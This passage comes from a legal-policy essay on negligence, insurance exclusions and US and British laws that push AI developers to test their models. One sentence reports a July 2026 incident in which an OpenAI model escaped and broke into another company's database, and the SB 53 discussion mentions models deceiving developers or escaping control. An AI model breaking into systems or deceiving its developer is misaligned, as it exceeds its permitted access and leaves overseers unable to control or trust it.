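So far, many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. Ordinary business policies often covered AI injuries because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that this is changing, partly because a single AI error can produce thousands of identical claims and insurers have few past losses to learn from. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. One excludes bodily injury and property damage, the harms for which developers most clearly owe a duty of care.

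The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). It removes coverage for the breach of any legal duty concerning the use of AI, which would probably include a deployer's careless failure to test.

In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, with no replacement available through state-regulated policies. But most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers sell separate AI policies, though *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (EconoFact, 2026) finds that most cover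 only specific types of risk.

The leading developers might need far more insurance than they can buy. Carrier Management (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person put the figure much lower. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. In October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

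Insurance exclusions could lead to more testing or less. A developer without insurance has to pay for injuries itself, so it has more reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays. But it also has no insurer with money at stake and the power to insist on a test, so nobody outside the company can overrule an executive who wants to launch early.

### When a company would rather not know

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model sometimes encourages delusions but releases it anyway, and a deluded user then attacks someone. The victim's lawyers can use the test results to help prove that the model encourages delusions and that the company knew it. Juries can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a serious risk. In the Tesla case, punitive damages were more than four times the company's share of the compensation.

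The company may also have to pay punitive damages itself. According to PropertyCasualty360's *General liability endorsements* (2025), the Insurance Services Office proposed a clause for use from January 2026 that excludes punitive damages from ordinary liability cover.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Liability can discourage makers of cars and chemicals in the same way, but regulators can order them to report dangers. He thinks the problem is worse for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

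He quotes an older version of the argument, from legal scholar Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). Berger explained why a maker of toxic substances might rationally decide that it is "not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose". An injured person normally has to prove that the substance can cause their type of illness, and if its maker never studies whether it can, there may be no proof. Berger proposed dropping that requirement and making companies liable for failing to develop and share important information about risks.

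Some direct evidence of this behaviour comes from cybersecurity. Trout reports that after a hack, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

The natural reply is that deliberate ignorance is itself careless, and Buick was not excused by its ignorance of the bad wheel. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if the company believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An email showing that a developer's lawyers had discouraged a test could be as damaging to the developer as a bad test result.

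This reply works well when a developer already has reason to test for a danger. After so many lawsuits over suicides, a chatbot company can't plausibly say that it never thought to test for that danger. The reply works much less well when only the developer could discover the danger. If no outsider suspects that a model behaves badly in some unusual situation, no claimant will know which missing test to complain about.

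Berger's argument is weaker for public chatbots, because outside experts can often run the missing test themselves. But they can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

Whether liability encourages testing also depends on what the company will do with the results. Testing mainly prevents lawsuits if the company will fix the flaws it finds, but a bad result creates the most legal risk for a company that would release the model anyway. Leading developers publish some embarrassing findings in their system cards, so fear of lawsuits hasn't stopped them from testing altogether, though outsiders can't see which tests they decided not to run.

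Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injured someone and then failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. He doubts this would remove the problem.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once a harm would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better than strict liability in this situation. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The risk is 2% without a safety programme. A basic programme costing $10 million would halve it, and two more extensive programmes, "advanced" and "comprehensive", would reduce it further.

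He doesn't calculate what each choice would cost the company under strict liability, but his figures are enough to do so. The company pays for the programme and can lose at most $5 billion in a disaster, while other people bear the remaining $195 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
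| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company would choose the basic programme, although society would do best with the comprehensive one.

Negligence law can change the company's choice because a company that meets the standard of care owes no damages. If courts require the advanced programme, the company can adopt it and avoid liability for $50 million, less than the basic programme's $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200 million, so the company would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

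Under Hand's formula, the company should adopt the comprehensive programme. In this example, though, negligence law improves the company's behaviour only if courts accept less care than that. This qualifies Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive programmes. The company has a financial reason to adopt even the advanced programme only if it thinks that programme has more than a 60% chance of satisfying a jury, assuming the basic one never would.

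His general point does hold for some richer companies. With $35 billion in assets, the developer would choose the comprehensive programme if negligence law required it, but only the advanced one under strict liability. With $50 billion, it would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule. The largest AI companies are worth far more, but the worst harms could be larger too. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, and no developer could pay for a pandemic on that scale if its model had helped someone to start it.

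Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that expects a court judgment to bankrupt it might rush out a risky new model, because a big success could save the company and a second disaster would cost it little more.

### Injuries that are hard to trace

Liability also gives a developer less reason to test if victims can't connect their injuries to its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Some harms, such as interference in an election, may not injure any particular person in a way that tort law recognises.

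Statistics can prove that a model has hurt people without showing whom it hurt. Suppose a chatbot's poor advice about blood-pressure medicine raises the number of strokes among its users from 20,000 a year to 21,000. The chatbot has caused 1,000 strokes, but on these figures the chance that it caused any particular patient's stroke is less than 5%. Unless records show who followed the advice, no patient can prove that it probably caused their stroke.

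Courts sometimes relax the rules when claimants can't identify which manufacturer harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but didn't know which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let her sue several manufacturers, each of which could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. That approach might help someone who knew that one of five similar models had caused an injury, but not a stroke patient who couldn't show that any of them had.

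Ramakrishnan notes that this difficulty can give developers a reason to choose a riskier type of release. A company that hosts its model keeps logs, whereas victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which openly published model the attacker used. A developer that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might therefore publish the weights. Under negligence law, it would at least have to consider that a jury might find publishing them careless.

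### Suing before anyone gets hurt

Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* discusses whether anyone can sue over such a risk before a disaster happens, and the lawyers' answer is "Not So Fast", according to its headline.

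A person usually can't claim damages in negligence just for being put at risk. Some American states let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of medical check-ups before they fall ill, but it is hard to see how that would apply to most AI risks.

In federal court, claimants also need standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The US Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them couldn't claim damages over those false alerts, because the agency hadn't sent their reports to any business and the risk that it would do so was not a concrete injury.

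Someone can ask a judge to order a test before an injury happens, but the injury has to be sufficiently likely and imminent. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), an appeals court rejected the case, partly because a speculative fear isn't an injury. People suing Anthropic would have a somewhat better argument, since the company itself acknowledges the danger. They would still struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent or that the test they wanted would prevent it.

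State courts have their own rules on standing, and an attorney general can sometimes sue without an injured person, as Florida's attorney general has done. But judges are reluctant to issue an injunction if damages would be an adequate remedy, or if the order would require them to supervise complicated technical work. A claimant could fairly reply that damages are inadequate if the company could never pay them. The judge would still need good evidence of the danger, and the company may be the only party able to produce it.

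### Would strict liability work better?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that the main problem with advanced AI is that developers and their customers get most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk, and that liability addresses this directly. He favours strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI. Developers would then have to pay even for injuries that no ordinary test would have prevented, which would give them a reason to invent better tests. Injured people wouldn't have to prove which missing test led to their injury.

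Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores a model's benefits to people other than its users. If users ask for code that is nearly always harmless but occasionally helps a hacker, a strictly liable developer has a strong incentive to refuse them all. He adds that courts have generally declined to impose strict liability on companies that merely sell dangerous things. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, worries that many injured people already have health insurance and would pay for similar cover again through higher prices.

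Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of insolvency either. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil accepts that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to make the disaster any smaller. He proposes punitive damages, which people could claim after disasters that AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls "nearly catastrophic".

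Suppose a type of failure causes one $200 billion disaster for every hundred $10 million accidents. Adding $2 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the company pay for the disaster in advance. If the company owed the extra damages regardless of what it knew, they wouldn't give it another reason to avoid testing.

This idea requires a warning accident to happen first, and a court would have to estimate how much worse the accident could have been. American law also generally reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages to reach ten times the compensation or more. In this example, they would be two hundred times the compensation.

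Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that stricter liability would make many AI systems safer. It would lead companies to buy more insurance, and insurance against hacking has a disappointing record. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. After an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They usually assessed security with a long questionnaire but based premiums mostly on revenue or industry, so companies that improved their security often paid no less. AI insurers could easily make the same mistake by ignoring a developer's evaluation results when setting premiums.

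Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also links the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' worries. Trout adds that insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters well. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years of operation.

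The record of cyber insurance gives us good reason not to expect insurers to do a regulator's job, but it is weaker evidence that liability itself can't make developers test. A developer that pays for injuries out of its own money has a financial reason to prevent them even without an insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that insurers may be able to predict frequent, visible accidents, such as crashes involving self-driving cars, but they are much less hopeful about chatbots, agents and rare catastrophes.

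Safety research is a further difficulty, as Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. If one developer spends $50 million inventing a better test for deception and publishes it, its competitors can use the test for free. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, even if all of them would be liable for the harm the test could prevent.

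## Have legislatures turned the duty of care into a duty to evaluate?

American legislatures have only partly turned the duty of care into a duty to evaluate. California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow their own published plans, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state tells developers which tests to run or what result is good enough. Several bills in Congress would go much further, but none is law.

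### Two attempts to legislate "reasonable care"

In 2024 California nearly wrote the duty of care into a statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and would have required annual outside audits.

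The bill also required each developer to have a written safety protocol. It referred, as Choi quotes it, to the "developer's duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Wiener changed the wording after developers objected, which brought the bill closer to ordinary negligence law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system would be used in a risky setting. Other critics feared that companies would stop publishing model weights if they were held responsible for what other people did with modified copies.

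These are reasonable objections to a regulatory statute, but the veto gave developers little protection in court. Ordinary negligence law has no size threshold, and a jury can still ask whether publishing a model's weights was careless. The veto did block the compulsory assessment, the audit and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before a disaster.

Colorado did enact a duty of reasonable care in 2024, though for a different harm. Its AI Act required developers and deployers of systems used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system before offering it, and deployers had to complete yearly impact assessments. A company that found a violation through adversarial testing and fixed it could have a defence if it also followed a recognised risk-management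 framework.

This went beyond negligence law. A job applicant unfairly rejected by software usually has no physical injury, and so normally has no negligence claim. The applicant may have a claim under discrimination law, but that law doesn't generally require employers to assess their software every year.

The Act never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says that legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. A federal court then temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says that the replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal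 challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead requires developers to give deployers documentation that includes a system's "known limitations" and known risks.

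The word "known" makes a big difference. Suppose a job-screening program wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants with foreign degrees and 10% of other qualified applicants. A developer that has measured this difference must tell employers, but one that never checked has nothing to disclose. Where commercially reasonable, rejected applicants can ask a trained person to reconsider their cases, which may correct individual mistakes but won't necessarily reveal the pattern.

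Senate Bill 26-189 gives companies one indirect reason to test. It generally voids contract terms that would make a developer or deployer pay for the other's part in unlawful discrimination, so neither can easily pass on the cost of its own part.

### What California and New York require

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) observed that state bills shifted from developer liability towards transparency after the SB 1047 veto. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside evaluators.

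A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. For risks from using models internally, it must also send summaries of its assessments to the state.

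A large developer that assessed nothing would therefore break the law. But if one developer promises to have two biologists question each model for a day and another promises six weeks of laboratory trials, both comply by keeping their promises. The second takes on more legal risk by promising more. Either can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer can count even if no one is hurt. These definitions may not cover an escape like the one in July 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke into another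 company's database.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company could save money by skipping a $2 million evaluation and paying one fine, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might cost it more.

The original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's legislature has since passed a bill that adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

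### Can an injured person rely on these laws?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't let injured people sue simply because a developer violated them, but a violation might still help a claimant prove negligence. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for help with making toxins, the developer skips the test, and a terrorist uses the model to kill 60 people. The victims' families could argue that the developer broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm.

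The parents of one teenager who died by suicide would have a much harder time making that argument, because SB 53 is aimed at disasters. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, might help them more. Ramakrishnan lists it among the new liability statutes. It requires operators to maintain a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue for damages or an injunction. The law doesn't explicitly require operators to test whether the protocol works, but an operator that never checked would have trouble showing that it maintained one.

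### Taking away defences and offering new ones

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In Abungu's example of an agent that turns on a stove at night, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the resulting fire was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

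This probably changes the law only slightly. Choi had already called unpersuasive the argument that a model is an independent actor that breaks the link between the developer and the injury. He wrote that the developer was responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if its exact behaviour was unpredictable.

Other proposals would give developers a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then use the certification as a defence to injury claims. The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in 2025, offered liability protection to developers that disclosed information about their models, including how they had evaluated them, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI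 developers to list training data* (2025).

A safe harbour could encourage testing by making it more certain that testing will protect a developer from liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a financial reason to choose the $50 million advanced safety programme only if a jury is likely to accept it as reasonable care. Certification could remove the uncertainty about the jury's decision. But if a lenient certifier accepted the $10 million basic programme, the developer could choose that instead and owe nothing after a disaster.

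Certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. A certificate can also become outdated as soon as a developer updates its model. It would be safer to treat certification as evidence of care that a claimant can rebut, and to limit it to the version and dangers the certifier examined. Disclosure alone, as in the RISE Act, is a poor reason to remove liability, because a company can accurately describe a bad test.

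### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability. It would settle a disagreement among American judges by treating AI systems as products. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated another draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Both proposals would strengthen the threat of damages, but neither would require testing beforehand.

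The three leading frontier bills would create duties that apply before an injury. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer must achieve:

| Bill | Who evaluates models | What applies before release |
|---|---|---|
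| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a full duty to evaluate, because it also covers models that a company uses only internally. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability might help a company that spends heavily investigating an AI intrusion but has no negligence claim because the model damaged nothing.

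The draft has supporters in both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time developers could have released several more generations of models.

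An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also required audits by licensed organisations. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules could address much of that concern. Without outside evaluators, the public has to trust each company's account of its own tests.

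Senate negotiators have considered combining a duty of care with a regulator's power to enforce it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text when Stan wrote in September.

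Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A later administration could drop that demand more easily than it could a statute.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can preempt state laws, and the effect on injured people would depend heavily on the federal statute's wording. In *Riegel*, a medical device case, a federal ban on additional state "requirements" also blocked negligence claims. If Congress used similar language for AI, developers could argue that it had preempted the common-law duty of care as well as SB 53.

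The Great American AI Act proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the act exempted laws of "general applicability" but could have displaced the states' frontier AI laws. Negligence law would probably qualify for that exemption, because it applies to brewers and drivers as well as AI developers.

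In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also sought uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, though the Senate negotiators' plan would have overridden state AI laws.

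A federal statute could even make it harder to stop a dangerous release, as Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* about a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Preempting state rules is easier to defend if Congress replaces them with a stronger duty to test and expressly preserves claims by injured people.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

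Britain has turned a duty of care into compulsory risk assessments, though mainly for social media and search engines. Lorna Woods and William Perrin, who developed the idea at the Carnegie UK Trust, drew on health and safety law, which requires employers to look for hazards before workers get hurt. The government proposed a single broad duty in 2019, but the Online Safety Act 2023 contains many specific duties instead.

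Online services must assess the risk that people will use them to spread illegal content, and must keep a written record of the assessment. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. A company must do another assessment before making any significant change to its service. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, without proving that the violation injured anyone.

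Ofcom also publishes codes of practice. A company that follows the recommended measures counts as having complied with the corresponding duties. This protects it from enforcement by Ofcom over those duties, but doesn't automatically defeat a negligence claim.

A similar law for AI could require a company to assess how a chatbot's new memory feature affects distressed teenagers before switching it on. Ofcom's powers under the 2023 Act don't cover every chatbot, because the Act focuses on content that users share and on search services. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

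A company can also complete a risk assessment without learning much about its product, even though Ofcom's guidance lists product tests among the evidence that services may need. A law for AI would work better if it let the regulator require a particular test when a company's evidence was weak.

### Did these laws create new duties?

Courts shouldn't give much weight to a developer's argument that legislators wouldn't have needed SB 1047 if negligence law already required reasonable care, and that the veto shows California rejected such a duty. Governors veto bills for many reasons, and a failed bill doesn't repeal the common law. Choi wrote days before the veto that courts "don't need to wait for legislation" to allow negligence claims against AI developers. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* the following year supported him by letting such a claim proceed under Florida's ordinary law.

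The laws that did pass also leave existing duties in place. SB 53's findings, which Ramakrishnan quotes, state that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This finding doesn't create an enforceable duty, but it suggests that legislators didn't want to abolish one. Colorado's new law expressly preserves existing remedies, including product liability, and complying with it is no defence to claims under other laws.

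These statutes spell out the old duty but also add new ones. Negligence law never required a developer to publish a safety framework, report an incident to the state or show its test results to an official before anyone was hurt. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges could fill this gap by changing liability rules, and wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers properly investigate risks.

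A weak statute could make some negligence claims harder to win in practice. A developer could tell a jury that it published its framework, followed it fully and reported every incident on time. This may impress jurors unless the claimant's lawyer explains that the developer wrote the framework itself.
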